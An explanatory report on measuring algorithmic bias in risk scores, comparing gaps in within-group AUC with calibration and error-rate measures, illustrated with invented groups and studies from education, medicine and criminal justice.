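# Measuring algorithmic bias as a gap in AUC between demographic groups, compared with calibration and error-rate measures

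## Risk scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer model treats different groups of people. Much of the research on it concerns risk scores, which are numbers that estimate how likely a person is to default on a loan, develop a disease or commit another crime. To compare scores across demographic groups, researchers can measure how well the score ranks people within each group, usually with a statistic called the AUC. They can also check whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group, or count how often decisions based on the score are wrong in each group. These comparisons can give conflicting results for the same model and the same people. Some researchers propose resolving the conflict by defining bias as a gap in AUC between groups, while others prefer one of the other measures.

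### Scores, labels and thresholds

A model computes a risk score from data about a person, such as age, blood pressure, past arrests or repayment history. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) lists the main uses as bail and sentencing, triage and preventive care, lending, and choosing which buildings or pipes a city should inspect first. These decisions often have more than two possible outcomes. A lender can use predicted default risk to set the interest rate as well as to accept or refuse the loan, and a clinic can offer more or less intensive help.

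An auditor checks a score against the outcome label, which records what happened to each person who was scored. In the simplest case, the label has two values. Positives are the people who have the outcome that the model is meant to predict, and negatives are those who do not. The outcome can be good or bad, so a positive may be someone who repaid a loan or someone who has cancer. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are positives. The label can be wrong or incomplete (a court can count rearrests but not the crimes that nobody reported), but the measures defined here all treat it as correct.

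The model's user turns the score into a decision by choosing a threshold and flagging everyone who scores at or above it. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that a person's score is the true probability *r* that they are a positive. Flagging them is a mistake with probability 1 − *r*, and not flagging them is a mistake with probability *r*. If a missed positive is four times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is the better choice when 4*r* is larger than 1 − *r*, so the threshold is 0.2. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. Kallus and Zhou expect the relative harm of the two mistakes to differ between scores that direct punishment and scores that direct help, so two users of the same model may have good reason to choose different thresholds.

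### One threshold: the confusion table

Once a threshold is set, each person falls into one of the four cells of a confusion table. The table below is for 100 imaginary people with a base rate of 20%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Negatives | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The false-negative rate is the share of positives who don't get a flag, here 5 of 20, or 25%. The true-positive rate, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of positives who do, the other 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives who get a flag, 10 of 80, or 12.5%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are positives, 15 of 25, or 60%.

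The error rates and precision have different denominators. Each error rate is the share of people with the same actual outcome who were misclassified. Precision is the share of flagged people who actually have the predicted outcome. A patient who has the disease cares about the false-negative rate, while a doctor seeing a flagged patient wants to know the precision.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 85% in this table. A rule that flagged nobody would reach 80%, because four in five people are negatives. This is one reason accuracy alone is a poor guide when the outcome is uncommon.

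### Every threshold: the ROC curve

A confusion table describes a single threshold, while the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers all thresholds. Its name comes from the Second World War, when engineers developed it to judge how well radar detected enemy objects.

The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold changes. When the threshold is so high that nobody is flagged, both rates are zero and the curve starts in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, each newly flagged positive moves the curve up, and each newly flagged negative moves it to the right. When everyone is flagged, both rates are 100% and the curve ends in the top right corner. A good score ranks most positives above most negatives, so its curve climbs steeply and then flattens. If a score is unrelated to the outcome,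 both rates rise at the same pace and the curve follows the diagonal.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, used one reader's ratings of CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems, 51 with abnormal scans and 58 with normal ones. The reader rated each image on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Flagging only the top rating catches 33 of the 51 abnormal cases (65%) and wrongly flags 2 of the 58 normal ones (3%). Adding the "probably abnormal" images catches 44 abnormal cases (86%) but wrongly flags 13 normal ones (22%). Adding the "questionable" images as well raises these numbers to 46 (90%) and 19 (33%), a gain of two true cases for six more false alarms. The ROC curve shows this trade-off at every threshold but does not determine which threshold to use.

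### The area under the curve

The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, as a fraction of the square it is plotted in. A perfect score has an AUC of 1, and a score no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. The CT reader's AUC is 0.893 if the points are joined with straight lines. Risk models in use often have AUCs between 0.7 and 0.8.

The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with a tie counting as half. For most purposes, this interpretation is the more useful one. Hanley and McNeil explain that the same quantity underlies the Wilcoxon test, an older statistical test of whether values in one population tend to be larger than values in another. They compare every possible pair of an abnormal and a normal image, 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs, and give a pair 1 point if the abnormal image has the higher rating, half a point for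 a tie and 0 otherwise. The total is 2,642 points, and dividing it by 2,958 again gives 0.893. The area equals this probability however the scores are distributed.

An example with six people shows why the two readings agree. Three positives have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negatives have scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Each cell gives the points for one pair of a positive and a negative.

| | Negative, 0.7 | Negative, 0.4 | Negative, 0.2 |
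|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive, 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The total is 6.5 points out of 9, so the AUC is 0.72. The table's columns give the same result as an area under the ROC curve. Each negative corresponds to a vertical strip one third of the square wide, and the height of the curve over that strip is the share of positives ranked above that negative. The share is 1/3 for the negative at 0.7. It is 2.5/3 for the one at 0.4, because the tie makes the curve slope upward across the strip and the area depends on its average height. It is 3/3 for the one at 0.2, which ranks below all three positives. The three strips have a total area of (1 + 2.5 + 3) / 9, or 0.72, which matches the pair count.

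Statisticians call this ability to separate positives from negatives "discrimination". This meaning is unrelated to unfair treatment, though work on algorithmic bias often uses the word in both senses. Medical papers also call the AUC the concordance statistic, or c-statistic.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves it the same, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* points out. Halving all six scores above keeps the AUC at 0.72 but lowers one person's predicted risk from 90% to 45%. At most one of those figures can be right, and the AUC can't be used to tell which. That is a question of calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, over the long run, it rains on 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain.

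Good calibration does not guarantee a good ranking either. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) gives the example of a forecaster who is perfectly calibrated because they state the long-run frequency of rain every day. But wet and dry days all get the same score, so every pair of a wet day and a dry day is tied and the AUC is 0.5.

### Groups A and B

The rest of the comparison uses two invented groups and one model that scores both. The scores are on an open-ended scale. Higher scores mean higher risk, but they are not probabilities. In the table, N(*m*, 1) means a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and variance 1.

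| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of negatives | N(0, 1) | N(−0.5, 1) |
| Scores of positives | N(1, 1) | N(0.5, 1) |
| Base rate | 29.2% | 20% |

Group B has a smaller proportion of positives than group A. On average, negatives in B score half a point lower than negatives in A, and positives in B score half a point lower than positives in A. Within each group, the average scores of positives and negatives differ by exactly 1 point.

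For normal scores the AUC has a simple formula. Draw a positive and a negative at random from one group and subtract the negative's score from the positive's. With a distance *d* between the means and a variance of 1 on each side, the result follows a normal distribution with mean *d* and variance 2, because the variances of independent draws add up. The positive outranks the negative when the result is above zero, and the probability of that is

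AUC = Φ(*d* / √2),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from N(0, 1) falls below *z*. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, give the general version, in which the square root of the sum of the two variances takes the place of √2.

In both groups *d* is 1, so each has a within-group AUC of Φ(0.707), which is 0.76. The AUC gap is the highest within-group AUC minus the lowest, so it is zero for A and B.

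An AUC of 0.76 is a middling value. Austin and Steyerberg report a similar AUC, 0.759, for a model that used only a patient's age to predict death within 30 days among 9,298 people admitted to Ontario hospitals with heart attacks. Their formula gave 0.760, even though real ages do not follow an exact normal curve. In their simulations, the formula was least accurate when the predictor had a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail on one side. The normal curves of groups A and B are therefore a simplification, but they probably don't distort the AUC itself very much.

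The formula does not include the base rates because the AUC compares one positive with one negative, regardless of how many of each the group contains. If half of group B were positives and the two bell curves stayed the same, its AUC would still be 0.76.

The groups share more than the area. When the two bell curves have equal variance, the distance between their means fixes the whole ROC curve. *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* derives the equation, which in the present terms is

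true-positive rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + *d*),

where Φ⁻¹ runs Φ backwards, from a probability to a score. With *d* equal to 1, a false-positive rate of 10% goes with a true-positive rate of 39%, and one of 20% goes with 56%, in A and B alike. Plotted on the same square, the two curves would lie exactly on top of each other. They do not, however, reach a given point at the same threshold. The 10% point corresponds to a threshold of 1.28 in group A and 0.78 in group B, and the ROC curve has no axis on which that difference could appear.

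An auditor can compare two such groups in three ways. Within-group AUC measures how well the score ranks people within each group. Calibration within groups requires a given score to correspond to the same observed risk in both; Kallus and Zhou describe it as the main fairness criterion for scores to which no threshold has yet been applied. Once there is a threshold, the auditor can also compare how errors are distributed between the groups. One well-known standard for this is equalised odds, which *Common fairness metrics*, from the documentation of the fairness-assessment toolkit Fairlearn, defines as equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups.

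*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) treats discrimination, calibration and classification as separate domains, alongside overall performance and clinical usefulness. Medical statisticians make these distinctions even when evaluating a model on a single population. So far, this report has compared groups A and B only on discrimination, which is how well the scores rank people. Later sections compare the two groups on calibration and classification.

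## What an AUC gap measures and why some researchers call it bias

The AUC gap between groups A and B is zero, and some researchers would conclude that the model is not biased between them. Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, introduced the AUC gap to compare models that predict which university students will drop out. It is the largest difference between the within-group AUCs of any two groups:

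AUC gap = max |AUC(*g*) − AUC(*g′*)|, over all pairs of groups *g* and *g′*.

If four groups have AUCs of 0.81, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.70, the gap is 0.11. The groups can overlap, so an auditor can include women, Black students and Black women in one calculation. Each group must contain at least one positive and one negative, or there are no pairs to compare.

The formula that Gardner and colleagues printed mistakenly omits the AUC, so it subtracts one group's average prediction from another's. Their text and results make clear that they meant to subtract AUCs. For groups A and B, whose average scores are 0.29 and −0.30, the printed formula gives 0.59 and the intended one gives 0. *Towards a Consistent Measure of Model Bias* (Lee, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) contains the same error. This brief comes from a research hub that advises teams building AI tools for maths teaching in low-income middle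 schools, and it recommends the AUC gap to all the teams as a common measure of bias. Three of its four authors also worked on the dropout study.

### Dropout prediction at four universities

Gardner and colleagues used records of first-year students at four public universities in the United States. The models predicted whether a student would enrol at the same university again the following autumn. Privacy law makes it hard for universities to share student records, so they shared only the trained models. The study compared four ways of getting a model for a given university:

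- A local model learns from that university's own past students.
- Direct transfer takes a model from one other university and applies it unchanged.
- Voting transfer averages the predicted probabilities of the other three universities' models.
- Stacked transfer trains a new local model, with the predictions of all four universities' models as extra inputs.

Each university had one local model, three direct transfers, one voting model and one stacked model, for a total of 24 schemes. The researchers trained on earlier years and tested on students from autumn 2019. They formed four groups by combining sex with a federal reporting category, "underrepresented minority", and calculated the AUC gap across the four. The table gives the results for logistic regression, the best-performing model type.

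| Students who stayed | Students in training data | AUC gap, local model | Standard error | Range over six schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24–0.36 |
| 80% | 20,000 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.11–0.16 |
| 94% | 20,000 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.08–0.19 |
| 98% | 30,000 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.32–0.49 |

These gaps are large. A difference of 0.3 could mean that a model ranks one group well and another not much better than chance. But the estimates are least precise at the two universities with the largest gaps, because one had few students and the other had very few who left.

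In 20 of the 24 schemes, the gap was statistically different from zero. That count is probably somewhat too high, because the gap is the highest of four noisy estimates minus the lowest, so it can't be negative and sampling error alone pushes it upwards. The gaps were considerably smaller when the researchers grouped students by sex alone or by minority status alone.

Women who were not from underrepresented minorities had the lowest AUC in 17 of the 24 schemes, so the group with the lowest AUC can be different from the one people usually worry about. The pattern also held for models trained at different universities, which suggests that the cause lies in the students or their records more than in any one model. One possible cause is case mix, meaning how widely true risk varies within the group.

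Gardner and colleagues also looked for a trade-off between a model's overall AUC and its AUC gap, and found no association after controlling for the university and the type of transfer (*p* = 0.73). They present this result as exploratory, and with four universities it is weak evidence that no trade-off exists. At all four, voting transfer had an AUC statistically indistinguishable from the local model's, and its AUC gap was no worse. A university with no past data of its own could apparently use other universities' models without losing much on either measure.

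### The argument for equal AUC, premise by premise

Many fairness measures compare how often each group gets a favourable decision, such as a loan. Gardner and colleagues argue that dropout prediction is different because neither "will stay" nor "will leave" is the favourable prediction, and a prediction helps a student only if it is correct. They concluded that the model should predict equally well for every group, and chose AUC to measure how well it predicts. The model is not tied to a particular decision, so there is no threshold at which to count errors, and accuracy is a poor guide because most students stay. The researchers also wanted to compare many groups at once.

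The AUC fits the premise that neither outcome is favourable, because it is the same whichever outcome the analyst calls positive. If the analyst makes students who stay the positives and reverses the scores to match, every pair still contains one student who stayed and one who left, and the model ranks the same pairs correctly.

The two mistakes a model can make need not be equally bad. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied early warning systems using 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. These systems give advisers a list of students at risk, and advisers don't proactively contact anyone else, so a struggling student the model misses is not offered help. A student who is doing fine but gets flagged takes up a scarce appointment and may feel singled out. A college could reasonably consider the first mistake worse, but the AUC doesn't account for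 how much worse.

The premise that a prediction must be correct to be useful is hard to dispute, but it supports calibration and error rates at least as well as it supports AUC, because they also measure whether predictions are correct.

A model may have no set cut-off while it is in development or when several schools will use it in different ways, but this is usually temporary. Suppose a school uses the model for groups A and B, counts future dropouts as positives, and contacts every student who scores 1 or more. It reaches 50% of the future dropouts in group A and 31% of those in group B, yet the AUC gap is still zero. Lowering the cut-off for group B to 0.5 would raise its figure to 50% without changing either AUC. Once a school has chosen a cut-off, students experience the errors at that cut-off, while the AUC averages over many others that the school will never use.

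Unbalanced outcomes are a good reason to avoid plain accuracy, but they don't distort false-negative and false-positive rates, because the first covers only actual positives and the second only actual negatives. The AUC ignores the base rate, which is a drawback because the base rate affects what share of flagged students leave. For example, a score with the same ROC curve as groups A and B could have a threshold that flags 39% of the students who would leave and 10% of those who would stay. About three in four flagged students are future dropouts if 43% of all students leave, but only about one in 14 if 2% leave, although the AUC is 0.76 in both cases.

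The AUC gap makes it simple to compare many groups, but the same subtraction works for any measure. For example, an auditor could report the highest false-negative rate minus the lowest. The result depends only on the best and worst groups and doesn't identify either. Adding a group can raise the gap or leave it unchanged but can't lower it, so audits that include different groups are not directly comparable.

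The argument therefore works best for an early-stage model that isn't yet tied to a decision, when the main concern is whether it has learned as much about one group as about another. Lee and colleagues recommend the measure more widely, for any model from which an analyst can derive an AUC, though they note that it can't locate the source of a bias or assess a chatbot's language. They say the measure assumes the goal is to make the most accurate predictions for all groups, but also that it counts a model as fair when it performs equally well for all groups. Those two aims can conflict when an analyst tries to close a gap.

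### What can close an AUC gap

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A strictly increasing function *f* preserves that order, so replacing every score *s* in one group with *f*(*s*) doesn't change that group's AUC.

1. For a positive with score *s* and a negative with score *t*, *f*(*s*) > *f*(*t*) exactly when *s* > *t*, and *f*(*s*) = *f*(*t*) exactly when *s* = *t*.
2. Every pair therefore gets the same 1, ½ or 0 points as before, and so their average, the AUC, is the same.

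The function can differ between groups. For example, adding half a point to every score in group B gives its positives and negatives the same score distributions as group A's, but group B's AUC stays at 0.76.

Recalibration usually stretches or shifts each group's scores until they match the risks observed in that group. This keeps the scores within each group in the same order, so it can't close an AUC gap. A coarse recalibration that gives several different scores the same value creates ties, which can change the AUC slightly. New thresholds can't close the gap either, because they don't change the scores.

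This limits what the buyer of a model can do. McConvey and colleagues describe colleges that get their early warning systems from vendors and can't inspect or retrain them, so they can only adjust the outputs. Such a college can give each group its own threshold or its own conversion from score to risk, but neither will remove an AUC gap. Even for measures that depend on a threshold, the researchers found that six methods of adjusting outputs shifted disparities among groups of students without consistently reducing them.

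Closing an AUC gap requires changing how the model ranks people within at least one group. Rescaling the scores does not change that ranking, so a gap can be useful evidence that the model lacks information about a group. It is better to close the gap by improving the ranking in the group with the lowest AUC, through more data on its members or inputs that predict their outcomes better, than by making the ranking worse in the group with the highest AUC.

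To illustrate the second route with groups A and B, suppose that a new medical test improves the model for group A only, increasing the distance between the average scores of that group's positives and negatives from 1 to 1.5. The AUC in group A rises to 0.86, while group B stays at 0.76. The model now has an AUC gap of 0.10, though its ranking is no less accurate in either group than before. Its developer could eliminate the gap by adding random noise with a variance of 1.25 to every score in group A, but that would only lower group A's AUC to Φ(1.5 / √4.5), or 0.76, without helping anyone.

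Something like this can happen by accident during training. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Franco, Mahlow and colleagues, 2026) used the AUC gap as its main fairness measure for models that separate malignant from benign skin lesions. One model, a quantum neural network simulated on ordinary computers, started with AUCs of 0.840, 0.722 and 0.681 for three groups of patients with different skin tones, a gap of 0.159. The researchers then retrained it with a method that penalises the model for retaining information about skin tone. The gap shrank to 0.011, the smallest in their skin-lesion experiments, but the overall AUC fell from 0.737 to 0.695. They did not publish the new AUC for each group, but with the groups so close together and the overall AUC so low, the AUC of the group that started at 0.840 almost certainly fell a good deal.

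Franco and colleagues had anticipated the problem and accepted a smaller gap only if overall AUC fell by no more than 0.02. The retrained network failed that condition, but another of their models met it, with a gap that shrank by 0.146 while overall AUC rose by 0.015. The 0.02 limit was their own convention, and a model could meet a condition on overall AUC and still seriously harm a small group.

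A different reply is to raise the lowest AUC rather than aim for equality. *Minimax AUC Fairness* (2022) gives an algorithm for this. During training, it repeatedly shifts weight towards the comparisons with the lowest AUC, both within and between groups, and adjusts the model to improve them. By this standard, adding noise to group A's scores achieves nothing, because the lowest AUC stays at 0.76.

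Strictly applied, though, the minimax rule doesn't forbid the noise either. It ranks a model with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.76 equal to one with 0.76 for both groups, so a developer needs a tiebreaker, such as higher overall AUC. The rule would also allow a large loss for the best-served group in exchange for a tiny gain for the worst-served one, and it can't make up for information missing from the data. In a test on the Adult data set, a standard benchmark, training on within-group AUCs alone reduced the differences between them only slightly.

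### Differential validity in employment testing

Researchers who study employment and educational tests argued about a similar measure decades earlier. They call a test valid to the extent that its scores correlate with a later result, such as a supervisor's rating or a student's grades. A test shows differential validity if this correlation differs between groups, and differential prediction if the best equation for predicting the result from a score differs between groups.

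*Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, a chapter in a US National Research Council study of an employment test called the General Aptitude Test Battery, explains why either can occur without the other. Test scores may correlate equally well with job performance in two groups, while members of one group do better at the job than members of the other with the same score. A single prediction equation for everyone would then underestimate the first group's performance and overestimate the second's.

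In the reverse case, the prediction equation is equally right for both groups but the correlations differ. Suppose that in both groups each extra point on the test goes with one extra point of job performance, and that actual performance varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of 1. If test scores have a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 0.5 in the other, the correlations are 0.71 and 0.45. This difference comes entirely from how spread out the scores are.

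For a yes-or-no outcome, an AUC gap corresponds to differential validity, and a difference in calibration corresponds to differential prediction. The correlation between score and outcome within a group, like the AUC, stays the same if every member's score goes up by ten points. The National Research Council committee considered differential prediction more important than differential validity because it bears directly on whether predictions are biased for or against a group. Defining bias as an AUC gap reverses that priority.

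The committee still thought the correlations were worth reporting, because many people suspected that the test had little value for minority workers. It analysed 72 studies, each with at least 50 Black and 50 nonminority employees. The average correlation between test scores and job ratings was 0.12 for Black employees and 0.19 for nonminority employees, and in a quarter of the studies the correlation for Black employees was 0.03 or less. Some of those low values must be due to chance, because the studies had only 87 Black employees on average. But if the true correlation for a group is close to zero, choosing among its members by test score is little better than choosing at random, and a well-fitted prediction equation doesn't help the capable applicants who are rejected. This is the strongest reason to care about an AUC gap, and it matters most when the lowest AUC is near 0.5.

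The slopes of the prediction equations differed significantly in only 2 of the 72 studies, though a single study of this size could easily miss a real difference. Across all 72, the slope tended to be somewhat steeper for nonminority employees, consistent with their higher correlations. Research on college admissions tests has also focused mostly on differential prediction. It finds that, on average, the tests predict slightly higher grades than Black and Hispanic students earn and slightly lower grades than women earn. In criminal justice, Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS score for predicting reoffending, later defended the score with a comparison of AUCs that it called "accuracy equity".

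### Reviews and current practice

The AUC gap has recently found qualified support in medicine. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, reviewed 42 studies and found 63 different fairness measures, of which only 19 were designed for health care. They recommend just three, each on a condition:

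- Equal AUC across groups, if the auditor pairs it with a comparison of calibration.
- Equal rates of flagging among people who are alike on legitimate factors such as other illnesses, if those factors don't interact with group membership.
- Net benefit in each group, which weighs correct flags against false alarms at a chosen threshold, if there is a clear clinical reason for using it.

Matos and colleagues generally prefer measures that don't require a threshold, because researchers often choose thresholds arbitrarily and clinics may use different ones. They insist on pairing the AUC with calibration because the AUC measures only ranking.

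The reviewers advise against several popular alternatives. They reject equality in the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against the share of positives found, because this area tends to be larger in groups with higher base rates, so the comparison favours them. They also reject cross-group AUC for now because too few studies have tested it in health care. They object to equalised odds because it combines two error rates into one result that is hard to interpret. This objection is more about clarity of reporting than about whether error rates matter, and they say the same rates can be reported side by side, with caution. These gradings are the reviewers' own judgements, and they did not run simulations to see how the measures behave.

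They recommend equal AUC but warn that gaps of the same size, such as 0.90 versus 0.80 and 0.70 versus 0.60, may have very different clinical implications. The table uses the normal curves from groups A and B to show how much the two cases can differ. It gives the share of positives flagged at a threshold that flags 10% of negatives.

| AUC | Positives found |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70% |
| 0.80 | 46% |
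| 0.70 | 29% |
| 0.60 | 18% |

In the first pair, both groups have a useful score, but detection is 24 percentage points lower for the second group. In the second pair, detection is 11 points lower for the second group, and neither group has a good score. The AUC gap is 0.10 in both pairs. Matos and colleagues suggest setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group, based on clinical needs, instead of pursuing equality regardless of the consequences. This resembles the minimax rule, but a fixed minimum can show that a model is not good enough for any group.

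Auditors have begun to use fixed limits on the gap. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes checks for medical models before hospitals adopt them. A model passes the AUC check only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its gap is below 0.05. *RISED* also limits calibration error in each group, and groups of fewer than 30 patients don't count towards the result. On a data set of 99,492 records from diabetes patients at 130 US hospitals, Bellibatlu and colleagues' model had an AUC gap of 0.262 and failed. They describe 0.05 as a starting value that users should adjust, and they don't derive it from any estimate of harm to patients. *KAISEN* (2026), another method for auditing clinical risk models, also reports the AUC gap and calibration error, along with the difference in error rates.

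A limit on the AUC gap does not, however, ensure that the AUC itself is high. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) applies the same limit of 0.05, along with a limit of 0.10 on differences in false-negative rates, to a model that predicts hospital readmission. The largest AUC gap was 0.030, between patients with different types of insurance, and the largest difference in false-negative rates was 0.034, so the model passed both checks. Its overall AUC was 0.689, and at the chosen threshold it missed about 39% of the White, Black and Hispanic patients who were readmitted.

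## Calibration within groups

A score can rank the members of two groups equally well and still mean a different level of risk in each. Calibration within groups is the requirement that a reported risk be correct in every group. If *R* is the risk that a model reports for a person, and *Y* is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, the model is calibrated within groups when

P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, group) = *r*

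for every group and every reported risk *r*. Of the people in group A who get a risk of 30%, 30% must turn out to be positives, and the same must hold in group B.

The scores of groups A and B are not probabilities, so a developer has to convert them before this test applies. At a score of *s*, the odds that a person is a positive are the group's base-rate odds, multiplied by the height of the positives' bell curve at *s* and divided by the height of the negatives' curve there. That gives 0.412 × exp(*s* − 0.5) in group A and 0.25 × exp(*s*) in group B. Both equal exp(*s* − 1.386), so in both groups the risk is

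1 / (1 + exp(1.386 − *s*)).

In both groups, a score of 0 means a risk of 20%, a score of 1 means 40% and a score of 2 means 65%. A model that outputs these percentages is calibrated in each group.

Sufficiency, a weaker condition than calibration, requires only that a given score correspond to the same risk in every group, even if the score does not equal that risk. The unconverted scores of A and B already satisfy it. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) distinguish the two conditions in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* and note that calibration implies sufficiency. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) use "calibration" to mean sufficiency in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, so two audits that both call a model calibrated may have checked different conditions.

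A score can satisfy sufficiency and still be badly wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the extreme case of a model that reports 1 minus the true risk, so that someone with a 90% risk gets 10%. Each score corresponds to the same true risk in every group, but anyone who relied on it would treat high-risk people as low-risk. Data collection can cause a milder version of this problem. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can lose calibration but keep sufficiency when a person's chance of being in the training data depends only on their outcome. If a hospital keeps the records of every positive case but only half of the negative ones, a model trained on them will double everyone's predicted odds. A patient whose true risk is 20% will then get a prediction of 33%, regardless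 of group.

### Why the group should not matter to the reader

Advocates of calibration as the test of fairness argue that a decision-maker should be able to interpret a score of 30% without knowing the person's group. Otherwise, using a single threshold means holding the groups to different standards.

This can happen without any change in AUC. Suppose groups A and B keep the same bell curves, but both have a base rate of 20%. Both AUCs are still 0.76, but a score of 1 now means a risk of about 29% in group A and 40% in group B. A clinic that offers help to everyone who scores 1 or more would help patients in group A once their risk reached 29%, but would not help a patient in group B with a risk of 35%.

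Corbett-Davies and Goel found that the same COMPAS score corresponded to different reoffending rates for women and men in Broward County, Florida. Fewer than 50% of the women who scored 7 out of 10 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men who did. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. A judge who treated every 7 alike would therefore detain some women who were less likely to reoffend than men the judge released.

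The argument assumes that people read the scores as probabilities, or at least compare them across groups. A college that contacts the 100 students with the highest scores needs sufficiency, but it doesn't need the scores to be correct as percentages. The argument also assumes that the labels are sound. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, a model can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate that group's offending.

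Even accurate labels can give a misleading picture of calibration when people act on the predictions. If doctors give effective treatment to most of the patients in one group, fewer of those patients have the predicted outcome. The model then appears to overstate their risk, although it may have been right about what would have happened without treatment. Neher and Wolfson (2026) describe this problem in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*. To avoid it, they compare predictions with an estimate of the outcome without treatment, which depends on a correct model of either the outcomes or the doctors' choice of whom to treat.

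### How auditors check calibration

Auditors usually check calibration within groups by drawing a calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram, for each group. The curve plots the observed rate of positives against the predicted risk. If the scores are perfectly calibrated in every group, all the curves lie on the diagonal. Sufficiency requires only that the curves coincide.

The simplest numerical check, calibration-in-the-large, compares a group's average predicted risk with its observed rate of positives. If the base rate in group A falls to 20% but the model still converts scores to risks as before, the average prediction in group A is 27.5%, so the ratio of observed to expected positives is 0.73. In group B, the average prediction and the observed rate are both 20%, so the ratio is 1.

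Averages can hide errors that cancel out. If a model gives half of a group a risk of 10% and the other half 50%, when the true rates are 20% and 40%, the average is 30% either way, yet every prediction is off by 10 percentage points. An auditor can detect these errors with the calibration slope, found by fitting a logistic regression of the outcome on the log odds of the predicted risk. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1, such as the 0.45 in this example, usually means that the predictions are too extreme. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends reporting the slope alongside calibration-in-the-large and the ratio of observed to expected positives, ideally for key subgroups such as ethnic groups as well as for everyone together.

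Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the whole curve in one number. An auditor sorts a group's members into bins by predicted risk and calculates

ECE = Σ (share of the group in the bin) × |observed rate − average predicted risk|,

summed over the bins. Some researchers square the differences instead. *KAISEN* also reports the largest difference in any bin, because an average can conceal one range of scores where the model is badly wrong.

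Bins are necessary because most models give nearly everyone a different predicted risk. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, each value then belongs to only one person, whose outcome is 0 or 1, so there is no rate to compare with the prediction. But grouping people can hide errors. Suppose a bin contains 100 people with a predicted risk of 25% and a true rate of 35%, and another 100 with a predicted risk of 35% and a true rate of 25%. The average prediction and the average true rate are both 30%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though all 200 predictions are wrong.

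Measured calibration can also depend on where the bins fall. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted three months of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different curves with 9, 10 and 11 bins. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of a language model's stated confidence differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, because most of its answers used the same few confidence values. But *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which studied models that label the pixels of an image, found that going from 20 to 50 bins changed the ECE only slightly for most methods and didn't change which methods did best.

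Demographic comparisons are especially vulnerable to chance error because some groups are small. Among ten people who each have a 30% risk, the share of positives will differ from 30% by about 11 percentage points on average, just by chance. Among 1,000 such people, it will differ by about 1 point. The ECE adds up the absolute differences, so a small group will tend to look worse calibrated than a large one even if the model is equally well calibrated for both.

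Several methods avoid fixed bins. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* recommends a smoothed calibration curve. Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression, which assumes only that the observed rate never falls as the predicted risk rises. Their algorithm starts with every distinct prediction in its own bin and merges neighbouring bins whenever the one with lower predictions has the higher observed rate, so the data determine the bins. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort people by predicted risk, multiply each person's error (outcome minus prediction) by the next person's, and average the products. If the model is calibrated, the products average out to zero. If it overstates the risk of both neighbours, their errors are negative on average, so the product is positive on average.

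Chatterjee and Barber prove that no estimator of calibration error can be accurate for every possible distribution of data, however large the sample. An auditor therefore has to make an assumption, usually that people with nearly equal predictions have nearly equal risks.

### Ordinary training tends to produce calibration

Developers often get approximate calibration within groups without trying. Liu and colleagues proved a bound that explains why. Define a model's loss as the average squared difference between its predicted risk and the outcome, and its excess loss as the amount by which this exceeds the loss of the best possible score, one that uses every available input and group membership. Define the calibration gap as the average absolute difference between the reported risk and the true rate among people in the same group with the same reported risk. Then

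calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss),

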